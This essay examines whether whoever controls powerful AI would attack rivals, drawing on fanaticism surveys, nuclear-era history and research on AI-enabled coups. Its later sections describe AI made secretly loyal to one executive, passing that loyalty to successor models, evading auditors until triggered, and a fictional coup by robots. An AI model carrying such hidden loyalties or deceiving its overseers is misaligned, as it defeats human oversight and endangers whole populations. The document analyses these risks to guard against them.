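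Requiring consistent answers greatly reduced the percentages. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. When a reader quoted much higher figures from a nearly unfiltered sample of 2,980 people, Althaus replied that everyone should ignore them because that sample clearly included many inattentive participants.

Screening improved the data, but it also removed about two-thirds of the participants, including 87% of those in Pakistan, and those who remained may not be typical. Comparisons between countries are particularly doubtful, because the British and American figures came from one online survey service and the figures for the other four countries came from another. Among Americans, 39% of those on the first service were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on the second, which is much closer to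 the share in representative surveys.

Even perfect data on this question would be a poor guide to who would order an attack. Respondents could endorse hell in a survey without consequences, and none of them could create one. Althaus and colleagues suspect that many people were hurrying to earn more per hour and just meant to express disapproval of evil. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent that few would ever suffer. Wanting to punish enemies is also different from starting a war to do it, and the respondents were not leaders. Agreement with creating hell did correlate with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), but these correlations are modest, since 1 would be a perfect match.

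According to the essay, people might never act on their answers, but a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. If so, the lack of effort that makes the answers unreliable would also make a real order easier to give.

### Cruelty and conviction

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They warned that such people could worsen international conflict, and could threaten humanity's survival if they had access to advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' career-advice profile *Risks from malevolent actors* also includes Machiavellianism and calls the four traits the "dark tetrad".

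Malevolence and fanaticism often occur together. Cruel people may be drawn to beliefs that justify cruelty, and a narcissist may invent a creed with himself at its center. Althaus and colleagues think that leaders of fanatical movements, such as Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, almost always have highly elevated dark traits, while their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Such judgments are hard to verify from a distance. Althaus and colleagues note that many people, including some non-communists, still doubt that Mao had these traits.

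The two can also occur separately. The serial killer Ted Bundy had virtually no ideology, while some fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction. Althaus had earlier written that sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, whereas fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers.

Malevolent people are usually selfish, so rivals may be able to dissuade them from striking first by threatening retaliation or offering them wealth and status. Many fanatics would die for their cause and would regard the same offer as an insult. A leader who is both cruel and fanatical might be the worst case, although a cruel leader who only pretends to believe in the cause would still have reason to fear retaliation.

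### Respectable ideologies and conquerors without a creed

Some readers thought the essay misidentified the danger. A doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia argued that confident, supposedly rational worldviews can also lead to mass violence. By this argument, a calm technocrat with a plan for everyone could be as dangerous as a zealot. The student gave the example of Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers that claimed to stand for freedom. The student also cited the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who argued that reason could become a tool of domination when people reduced it to calculation and control.

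Althaus replied that the Nazis had rejected Enlightenment values from the start and had merely used trains and bureaucracy efficiently. On Indonesia, Althaus agreed that the United States was substantially responsible, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. Althaus argued that American officials had betrayed liberal principles and so had to hide such operations from Congress and the public.

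Another commenter objected that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in much the same way. Althaus answered that Marxism-Leninism concentrates power in a single party by design, whereas liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct abuses. This is a real difference, but correction came too late for the people who died in Indonesia, and a successful first strike with AI might leave no independent courts or newspapers to expose and correct abuses.

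The reasoning can also become circular. If people call an ideology fanatical whenever it has led to a massacre, they will naturally find fanaticism behind massacres. To avoid this, they would have to apply the definition in advance, and to liberal governments as readily as to theocracies. An elected leader could have all three features of fanaticism by being certain that a rival's AI would end freedom forever, regarding everyone on the rival's side as evil, and being willing to do anything to stop them.

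A different critic pointed to conquerors who seem to have needed no ideology. The critic wrote that magically eliminating fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The Mongols wanted an empire and had a very effective way of fighting, but they did not consider their enemies evil, and their early empire was religiously tolerant. The critic thought that Western colonizers would also have won without an ideology, through material superiority, and concluded that the best protection is to spread power widely.

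In reply, the authors pointed out that fanaticism had helped cause eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that Genghis Khan may have believed Heaven had destined him to rule. They also argued that great inequality of power need not lead to war. From about 1990 to 2015, for example, the United States was far stronger than any rival, and wars between states were unusually rare. They thought pure conquerors would be more open to compromise than fanatics and would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

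This last point is persuasive about what would happen after a victory, but less so about whether a leader would attack. A conqueror needs only to want what others have and expect to win. The ambitious leader in the earlier example would attack with a 95% chance of winning, but not at even odds. If AI made victory nearly certain, many leaders with ordinary aims would find the odds good enough to attack, and ideology would matter less.

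### Is "unusual" the right word?

Dangerous beliefs can be common. Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or roughly 6–12% of humanity, could reasonably count as ideological fanatics, including Christian and Muslim fundamentalists, extreme nationalists and revolutionary communists. The estimate is very rough because it relies mainly on surveys about support for violence, many of them 10 to 20 years old, and depends heavily on who counts as a fanatic.

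If five holders were a random sample of humanity, these percentages would imply a 27–47% chance that at least one was a fanatic. But holders will not be a random sample. The contest for power may favor ruthless people, while the institutions that choose leaders may screen some of them out.

Rare beliefs can be harmless in practice. Negative utilitarians prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness, and a radical version of this view might seem to recommend ending all life. Althaus and colleagues think that almost certainly fewer than 1,000 people hold the radical view, and they note that prominent negative utilitarians, such as the writer Brian Tomasik, emphasize cooperation and compromise. A pacifist president's beliefs would also be unusual, but would make a first strike less likely.

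## How have leaders with extreme aims or overwhelming weapons behaved?

No leader has had both extreme aims and a weapon that could overpower every rival at once, so we can test the argument against history only in parts. The American government of the late 1940s had the atomic bomb, but its aims were fairly ordinary. Mao Zedong and Ayatollah Khomeini had extreme aims but no weapon that could overpower all their rivals. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had extreme aims and a homemade nerve agent, which he used in attacks.

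### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 16, 1945, when it first tested one, until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Like the first holder in Herd's argument, American leaders expected to lose their lead, and the rival catching up was Stalin. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial influence on policy in those years. The forecasts were poor. In July 1949, the month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

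Some eminent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, hoped to force the Soviet Union into a world government and so prevent a later war of annihilation. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, although he denied it for a time. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* reads the same statements as those of a "non-absolute pacifist", someone who opposes most wars but not all. Much of the dispute is over whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one. Russell accepted in a 1959 BBC interview that you can't make such a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

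Russell's reputation suffered. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on the desirability of preventive war, as Bone recounts. Russell is a good example of the benevolent striker, since he wanted to save humanity and thought delay would be fatal.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the plutonium bomb, reportedly said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. Winston Churchill, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay also appear on lists of people who favored preventive war. Some lists include the physicist Leo Szilard on much weaker grounds. In a 1944 letter he called for rigid control of all uranium deposits, "if necessary by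 force", but he did not call for bombing Moscow.

According to the historian Gentile, the idea of attacking first was also widespread among American military planners, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended a powerful national ideal. That ideal evidently mattered enough to make them guarded in what they said, but it did not stop them from considering a first attack.

Practical obstacles may have mattered more. The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and only about 30 aircraft that could drop them. President Truman was shocked when officials told him in 1947 how small the stockpile was. In 1949 a military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs could kill 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun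 much of Western Europe. The chance of winning was low and the consequences of a failed attack were very serious, so even a leader with no scruples had good reason to wait.

NSC-68, a secret Truman administration policy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably wouldn't work. That September, a week after the navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, Truman said in a broadcast that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war.

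A shortage of bombs probably explains most of the United States' restraint from attacking the Soviet Union up to 1948, and much less of it afterwards. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and little means of delivering them to American cities. President Eisenhower privately asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favorable moment. He decided against it, and by the end of 1954 his government had formally ruled out preventive war. But the Soviets could still have devastated Western Europe, so it isn't clear how much of this later restraint came from conscience.

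The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring. For Truman and Eisenhower, striking first meant burning cities full of people in a war that everyone would know they had started. A leader with powerful AI who could quietly disable a rival's computers, perhaps without killing anyone at first, would have much less reason to hold back. The people who favored attack were not fanatics, which fits the earlier point that good enough odds can tempt leaders with ordinary aims.

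### Leaders thought to be beyond deterrence

In Moscow in November 1957, Mao told other communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. No threat of retaliation could restrain a leader who meant this literally. In 1963 the Kennedy administration was worried enough to sound out the Soviet government about stopping China's bomb program, possibly by force, but the Soviets were not interested.

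China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, pledged the same day never to use nuclear weapons first, and kept a small arsenal for decades afterwards. Mao took risks by picking fights with nuclear powers, but he took care to keep the fights limited. He had sent troops to fight the Americans in Korea, and in 1958 his forces shelled islands held by Taiwan, although he told them not to fire on American ships. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards. When Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear attack later that year, China's leaders agreed to talks and then left Beijing in case the talks were a trick.

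Mao's words in 1957 may well have been a bluff. China had no nuclear weapons then, and a weak country benefits if its enemies think it can't be frightened. However, Mao was always weaker than the two superpowers, so his conduct shows that a revolutionary with terrifying rhetoric could be deterred. We can infer much less from it about what he would have done if nobody could have hit back.

Fidel Castro went further than Mao. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. He later said he had expected Cuba to disappear in the resulting war. Khrushchev refused, and it mattered greatly that he, not Castro, controlled the missiles. Castro's request was conditional on an invasion, so he was not proposing a first strike as defined here, but it shows that a leader can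 recommend an action he expects to destroy his own country.

People have argued for years about whether Iran's rulers would make such a choice. Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador to the United States, said some Israeli experts believed that Iran's leaders might sacrifice half their population to eradicate Israel. Andrew Grotto, a national security analyst, examined such claims in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). According to passages reproduced in *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (Scoblete 2013), Grotto found no real evidence for the claims and attributed their popularity to repetition. He added that no government in recorded history had knowingly followed policies that would directly cause its own destruction.

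This historical claim is strong, but it depends on the word "knew". A leader who expects God to grant victory does not know that an attack will end in ruin. Rulers who have no wish to die can therefore destroy their country through overconfidence without contradicting Grotto's rule.

The evidence is even harder to interpret because leaders can benefit from seeming suicidal. The historian Victor Davis Hanson argued that a ruler who convincingly announced a wish for the apocalypse could, in theory, escape some of the usual rules of deterrence. The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State* replied that the only people who seemed convinced of such a wish were those calling most loudly for an attack on Iran. It also called it absurd to think that a medium-sized regional power would be harder to contain than the Soviet Union had been. This second argument is weak, since Iran's size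 would be irrelevant if its rulers really did not mind dying. A better argument is that their record shows they want to survive.

Khomeini's record supports both sides. According to Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, he faced significant opposition at home to continuing the war with Iraq, especially after Iraq offered to settle in 1982, but he fought on for another six years, with huge losses for Iran. He let great numbers of other people become martyrs, yet he accepted a ceasefire in 1988, when the survival of his government was in doubt. Owen, in *Trump is walking into a holy war*, quotes his lament that those who had died as martyrs were happy and that he was unhappy to have survived.

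The dispute revived in 2026, when the United States and Israel killed Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, in an airstrike at the start of a new war. That March, Michael Nazir-Ali, a former Anglican bishop who is now a Catholic priest, argued in *Don't expect Iran to surrender* that outsiders had misunderstood Tehran's defiance, which he traced to a long Shia history of persecution that taught believers the virtue of suffering. Pentin, in *Shia Culture of Martyrdom Key to Understanding Iran, Says Msgr. Nazir-Ali*, summarizes him as arguing that Western governments should include this "martyr complex" in their strategic calculations. That may be good advice for predicting how long Iranians will resist an attack, but refusing to surrender under bombardment is very different from starting a war that is certain to end in national destruction. Plenty of countries with no cult of martyrdom have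 also refused to surrender.

Iran's rulers also lacked nuclear weapons throughout these years, so nobody has seen how they would behave with such weapons. In both China and Iran, a leader's reputation for being impossible to deter gave other governments a reason to consider striking first. A leader with frightening beliefs who controlled powerful AI could unintentionally provoke an attack in the same way.

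### A religious leader who did attack

Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. Aum tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and anthrax in 1993, but the toxin had no known effect and the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. In 1994, the group killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. On March 20, 1995, members carried bags of impure sarin onto Tokyo subway trains and pierced them with sharpened umbrella tips. Thirteen people died soon afterwards and thousands needed treatment.

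Aum did not kill more people because it lacked the skill to make a pure agent or spread it efficiently, not because conscience held it back. The Japanese state was far stronger than Aum, but the threat of punishment did not prevent the attack.

The timing of the attack suggests that Asahara had a practical motive as well as the prophecy. He knew that police were about to raid the group and apparently hoped to disrupt them. Like the ambitious leader who faces prison, he had little to gain by waiting. He also showed no desire for martyrdom. Police found him two months later in a hidden compartment at the group's compound, with a large sum of cash.

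Aum is also very unusual, because many religious groups have expected the end of the world but hardly any have tried to bring it about with chemical weapons. Its attack proves that a leader like this can exist, but we can't estimate from one attack how likely such a leader is among the few people who command powerful AI.

### Revolutionaries and dictators in the statistics

Individual cases can be found to support either side. Colgan compared 1,076 leaders in 170 countries between 1945 and 2001. He counted a government as revolutionary if its leader had come to power through armed force or a mass uprising and then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, the official ideology or the relationship between religion and the state. He excluded governments that foreign powers had installed after a major war and the first government of any new state. By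 this definition, 84 of the leaders headed revolutionary governments.

Colgan counted the *militarized interstate disputes* each country began each year, meaning cases in which it threatened, displayed or used force against another state. The analysis controlled for population, wealth, democracy, the number of neighbors and the time since the country's last dispute, among other things. Revolutionary governments began considerably more disputes than other governments. Revolutionary governments in countries where oil exports made up at least a tenth of the economy were more than three times as likely as other states to begin one.

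Colgan offers two explanations for the aggressiveness of revolutionary leaders. Cautious people seldom win revolutions, and the winners get used to settling political conflicts by force. They also tend to dismantle the institutions that could restrain them. Oil makes both problems worse because it gives the leader money to buy political support and weapons. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power after a ruinous war with Iran and again after his defeat in Kuwait. In countries without revolutionary governments, oil had little or no effect on aggression. An obedient AI that could earn money and do the work of officials might similarly free a leader from depending on other people. If so, the same pattern suggests that it would be most dangerous in the hands of someone who was already aggressive.

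Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) divided dictatorships by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. In a *personalist* dictatorship, nobody can reliably restrain or remove the leader. Weeks found that personalist dictators and military juntas were more inclined to start conflicts, while civilian dictatorships with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. A ruling party that can dismiss its leader may therefore provide some of the protection against conflict that voters do.

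Colgan and Weeks then combined their subjects in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), which argued that revolutions lead to war partly by changing a country's domestic political structures. Earlier work had concentrated on the international system. If a revolution leaves one person in unchecked control, the danger comes from that lack of checks as well as from the leader's revolutionary beliefs. These causes are hard to separate because the people who rise to the top of personalist regimes also tend to be those most willing to use force.

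These results support the claim that leaders differ in how readily they attack. With five holders who each had a 1% chance of attacking per year, the earlier formula gave a risk of about 40% over ten years. If one of the five is a revolutionary whose yearly risk is 3%, the total rises to 51%. The increase is serious, but the four ordinary holders would still account for more than half of the risk, which does not fit Herd's picture of a single ruthless holder who dooms everyone else.

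Even the threefold figure may not apply here. Most militarized disputes are threats, shows of force or border clashes, and a government that starts three times as many of them is not necessarily three times as likely to start an all-out war. Colgan's revolutionary oil states account for only 125 of the 6,407 country-years in the data. The definition of revolution also doesn't depend on what the revolutionaries believe, so replacing a theocracy with a monarchy counts as much as the reverse. Dangerous surroundings could also explain some of the apparent aggression. The link between military regimes and starting conflicts disappears in comparisons that account for threats to their territory.

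### Who was behind the worst atrocities?

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues compiled 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The episodes killed 266 million people in total. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these deaths, and eight of those ten were driven largely by fanaticism. The other two were King Leopold's rule in the Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War, which the essay attributes mainly to competition between great powers.

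Althaus and colleagues linked fanatics to 174 million of the 266 million deaths in the dataset, a clear majority. They attributed 40 million to people who were not fanatics and the rest to neither group. They give the fanatics' share as 69%, but 174 million is 65% of 266 million, so the published percentages apparently use a smaller total of about 250 million.

The classifications are more open to question than the arithmetic. Nearly every atrocity involves some hatred and some self-interest, so classifying one means judging which mattered most. Even the two exceptions involved some fanaticism, in the form of colonial racism and fervent nationalism. Althaus and colleagues say that they are not historians and remain unsure about many of their decisions. For instance, they split the Second World War into three entries, and treating it as one would have brought two other events into the top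 ten. They also left out accidental famines. Including them would have added the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, but also several in British India.

Almost 80% of the deaths linked to fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes, so extreme beliefs are as hard to separate from unchecked power here as in the research on dictators. Althaus and colleagues argue that the beliefs came first. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held fanatical views years before they took power, and they built regimes to suit those views. The argument is persuasive for these three men, but others with similar views never gained power, so they aren't in the data.

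That omission matters for predicting what a holder of powerful AI would do. The tally shows how many of the atrocities involved fanatics, but the prediction depends on how many fanatical leaders commit atrocities when they have the chance. The two numbers can be very different. North Korea, one of only three authoritarian states described in the essay as clearly fanatical, has had nuclear weapons since 2006 and has not used them.

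*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) argues that revolutionary leaders are more willing than others to commit mass killing. But killing people at home is much safer for a leader than attacking another country, because prisoners and peasants can't retaliate as a foreign army can. Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people executed in the Great Purge, but when the Americans and British supplied West Berlin by air during his blockade of 1948 and 1949, he gave up the blockade rather than shoot down their planes.

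Some fanatical governments have attacked strong enemies. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own, but an American oil embargo was weakening their forces every month, so they thought waiting was worse than gambling on an attack. Both attacks ended in disaster for the attackers. An AI that made retaliation impossible would remove the danger that deterred Stalin over Berlin. People in other countries would then be as defenseless as his own citizens were, so his treatment of those citizens would be a better guide than his caution over Berlin to what such a leader might do.

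## Could one person give the order without others' consent?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days. But one refusal is seldom enough. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units fired on the crowds.

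Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for others' consent. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote. They think it would let even one person overthrow a democratic government, which would be a first strike on the attacker's own country. That person might have AI that openly obeys them, AI that is secretly loyal to them, or sole access to the strongest AI.

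The plotter would not need to control the whole army in any of these cases. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They may capture a radio station, or gather the top generals, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A few battalions have sometimes been enough. By the same logic, Davidson thinks that secret control of 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots should stand aside in such a crisis, though it sounds safe, would therefore favor whoever moved first.

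To attack a foreign rival, a head of state who already commands the armed forces would need only subordinates willing to carry out the order, not a coup. The head of an AI company has no such authority and would have to hide the attack from the government, and probably from most of the company's staff.

### AI that openly obeys one leader

Heads of state are best placed to get AI that obeys them personally, because they can ask for it in public. They formally command the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to want military AI to follow their orders. Generals could make similar demands about the systems under them, and chief executives could do the same for the AI that replaces their engineers.

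Before one person could give the order without others' consent, the armed forces would have to replace many soldiers with robots that need no human operator. The designers would have to put the leader's orders above the law, or fail to settle which comes first, and courts and legislators would then have to let the robots into service. Forethought imagines this happening in a crisis, when a military racing against a rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Davidson said on AXRP that current law might allow American military robots to follow the president's instructions alone. Human soldiers in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too, which helps explain why established democracies so rarely have military coups.

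A leader could also greatly reduce the need for others' consent without using robots. Officials have some freedom in how they apply rules, and they can stall, leak or resign. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that automating their decisions could push a free society toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to restrain. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies even without AI. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

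Such leaders have needed a plausible ideology to hold their supporters together, and Davidson thinks this has limited what they could do. They would not need to persuade AI officials, which would matter most for leaders with unusual visions. A nationalist can usually find enough human followers, but someone who wanted to hasten the end of the world would normally struggle to recruit enough officials.

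### AI with a hidden loyalty

The head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to build a hidden loyalty into AI, although Forethought also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. The executive would first replace human researchers with AI that follows instructions, then tell that AI to make its successor secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next. Eventually one would design or run weapons for the armed forces, behaving normally until the executive gave the order.

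This would be very hard while many people still work on each model, because somebody would probably notice. The plan could work only if AI did nearly all of the research and outside auditors lacked either the access or the tools to find the loyalty. The armed forces would also have to depend on a single supplier, or on several suppliers that all used the same company's AI. Some of the work of building AI is already automated. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that it would not be safe to let Claude build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision.

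Even an executive with no human researchers left would run a serious risk of discovery. On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that somebody might find a stored copy of the model years later and examine it with better tests. Armed forces also use hundreds of different systems, and a plotter would have to control enough of them while military contractors checked the designs for signs of foreign interference. A head of state who openly demands obedient AI would not have to keep its obedience secret.

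Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised another difficulty. An executive who had taught an AI to deceive everyone else would have reason to fear that it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson was not convinced, because a company could check the AI's real aims with tests it kept secret from the AI. But he accepted that a plotter would want to push the AI into the armed forces quickly, and might hesitate for fear of losing control of it.

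### Sole access to the strongest AI

Company executives have early access to the strongest AI by default, since their companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A president or general would have to demand access, probably by citing national security. For early access to enable a coup, one project would have to pull far ahead of the others, and a few people inside it would have to keep the best models from everyone else, including colleagues and regulators.

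Restricting access to powerful AI can be justified. In 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public its model Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their own systems first. This was probably prudent, but it let a private company decide who could prepare for a new kind of attack.

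People with much better AI than anyone else could use it to hack the army's robots, to plan a political campaign against courts and legislatures, or to design and build weapons in secret, without human workers who might report them. Building weapons in secret would be possible even if the army had no robots to hack, but it depends on the boldest assumption in the Forethought analysis, that one project's AI could do more thinking about weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Hacking would require a smaller lead in AI if most military robots shared the same flaws, as they might if one company's AI had designed them all in a hurry.

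Forethought combines all these dangers in a fictional example set in 2030. The American government puts a scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge of a single national AI project, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, he has the AI secretly make every later system loyal to him, and the armed forces acquire large numbers of drones and tanks with this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He promises a more rational government and isn't a zealot. He resembles the well-meaning leaders who strike first because they think waiting would be worse.

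### Would that person have extreme aims?

The most openly fanatical governments are far from leading AI. The three states that Althaus and colleagues class as clearly fanatical together produce about 0.5% of world output. Data centers for the strongest AI could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to those states' combined annual output. The leading companies are American, so an extremist would normally have to rise to the top of one of them or win the US presidency. Investors, colleagues or voters would have many chances to notice the extremist's views along the way.

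This is good evidence against a theocracy building the first superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about people who simply want to rule, because anyone who attempts a coup presumably wants power, whatever else they believe. Davidson agreed when Filan suggested on AXRP that a person who stages a coup is probably "a bit of a bellicose person". Colgan's point that cautious people seldom win revolutions would apply here too.

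But AI might also make coups easy enough to tempt less ruthless people. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Davidson expects company heads to want somewhat more influence, as most people would, but thinks they might be unwilling to order that an AI be made secretly loyal to them. Someone who seized power opportunistically could have quite ordinary views about foreign rivals.

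Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that two of the necessary steps might each have a probability of about 40%, which gives 16%, then wondered whether the figure should be higher because either a company head or a president could do it. Althaus and colleagues roughly estimate that 6–12% of people are ideological fanatics. If the leaders of such coups were fanatics at the same rate, the chance of a fanatic taking over the United States in this way would be about 1%. Competition for power could easily make the true figure several times higher or lower.

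An extremist might also steal a model instead of building one. AI companies have long worried about theft. In July 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sent colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). A thief would avoid the scrutiny that a chief executive or president faces. However, much of the power of advanced AI would come from running millions of copies at once, and a small group with a stolen model could run far fewer copies than its owner could. Theft would therefore help a large state with its own data centers much more than it would help a cult.

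### Arguments among the people building AI

OpenAI's founders argued about this problem in 2017, while negotiating over a new for-profit company that Elon Musk wanted to lead. Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed Musk and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want this, but they feared he would change his mind. They noted that Musk himself worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival company DeepMind, and they thought it wrong to create a structure that would let anyone become a dictator. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court records.

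In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI and Musk still disagree about what happened. OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms because one person's control would have gone against its mission. Musk's court filing, as quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, says that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". Musk had apparently told the two researchers that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered in the email that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Their resignation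 would matter even less if AI could do their work.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its existing models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* counts the episode among AI's frightening scenarios. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later wrote that he had risked the company's future and that no other AI company had done the same.

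Both positions are reasonable. Elected governments are supposed to control their armed forces, and a company that can veto military decisions has significant power that nobody voted to give it. But if robots replaced soldiers who could refuse orders, the company supplying their AI might be one of the few parties outside the government still able to refuse. Its refusal would have little effect, though, if a competitor were willing to sell similar AI.

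A third dispute, in November 2026, was about giving decisions to AI itself. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to the article, Amodei had said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should go to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

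Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished using AI to govern from using it for tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said his views on automating tasks were mixed and similar to those of other AI leaders. Axios stood by its article.

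All three executives say that people should stay in control, but a dictator with an obedient robot army would also meet that standard. Amodei also wants democratic processes to govern AI and has warned against AI companies usurping power, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI needs international oversight. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but many of the people who could refuse a ruler's order have jobs that consist of tasks. An army that automated its radio operators, mechanics and drone pilots one job at a time might never decide to hand over power, yet it would still end up with hardly anyone who could disobey.

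### Would governments take control first?

Many people doubt that a government would ever let a company get that far. Governments have police, courts and armies, and officers can arrest a chief executive who doesn't yet have an army of robots. Davidson thinks a government that tried could gain a great deal of control over how companies use their AI. OpenAI's founders foresaw something similar. In 2017 Brockman sketched a path for the organization from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project (when: ??)".

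Herd expects that governments will probably want this control once they see AI as a source of military power, as they did with nuclear weapons. He thinks outright nationalization would be clumsy and that governments have easier options. A couple of officials might politely ask each leading company to let them follow its progress, and the government could turn to laws on exporting military technology if a company refused. He is unsure whether governments would act in time to stop the technology from spreading, or whether the world would be better off if they did. Fewer holders would mean fewer chances for one of them to order an attack, but rival governments might race each other even harder than companies do.

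Forethought thinks the risk of a coup would rise if a government put all its AI research into a single project. No rival would have the expertise to check the project's AI for hidden loyalties, and no competition would push the project to share its best models. The whole government and army would also depend on the same AI, so a single flaw could affect everything. However, Davidson thought, speaking on AXRP, that a very carefully designed national project could make a coup less likely because so little restrains AI companies today, although several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

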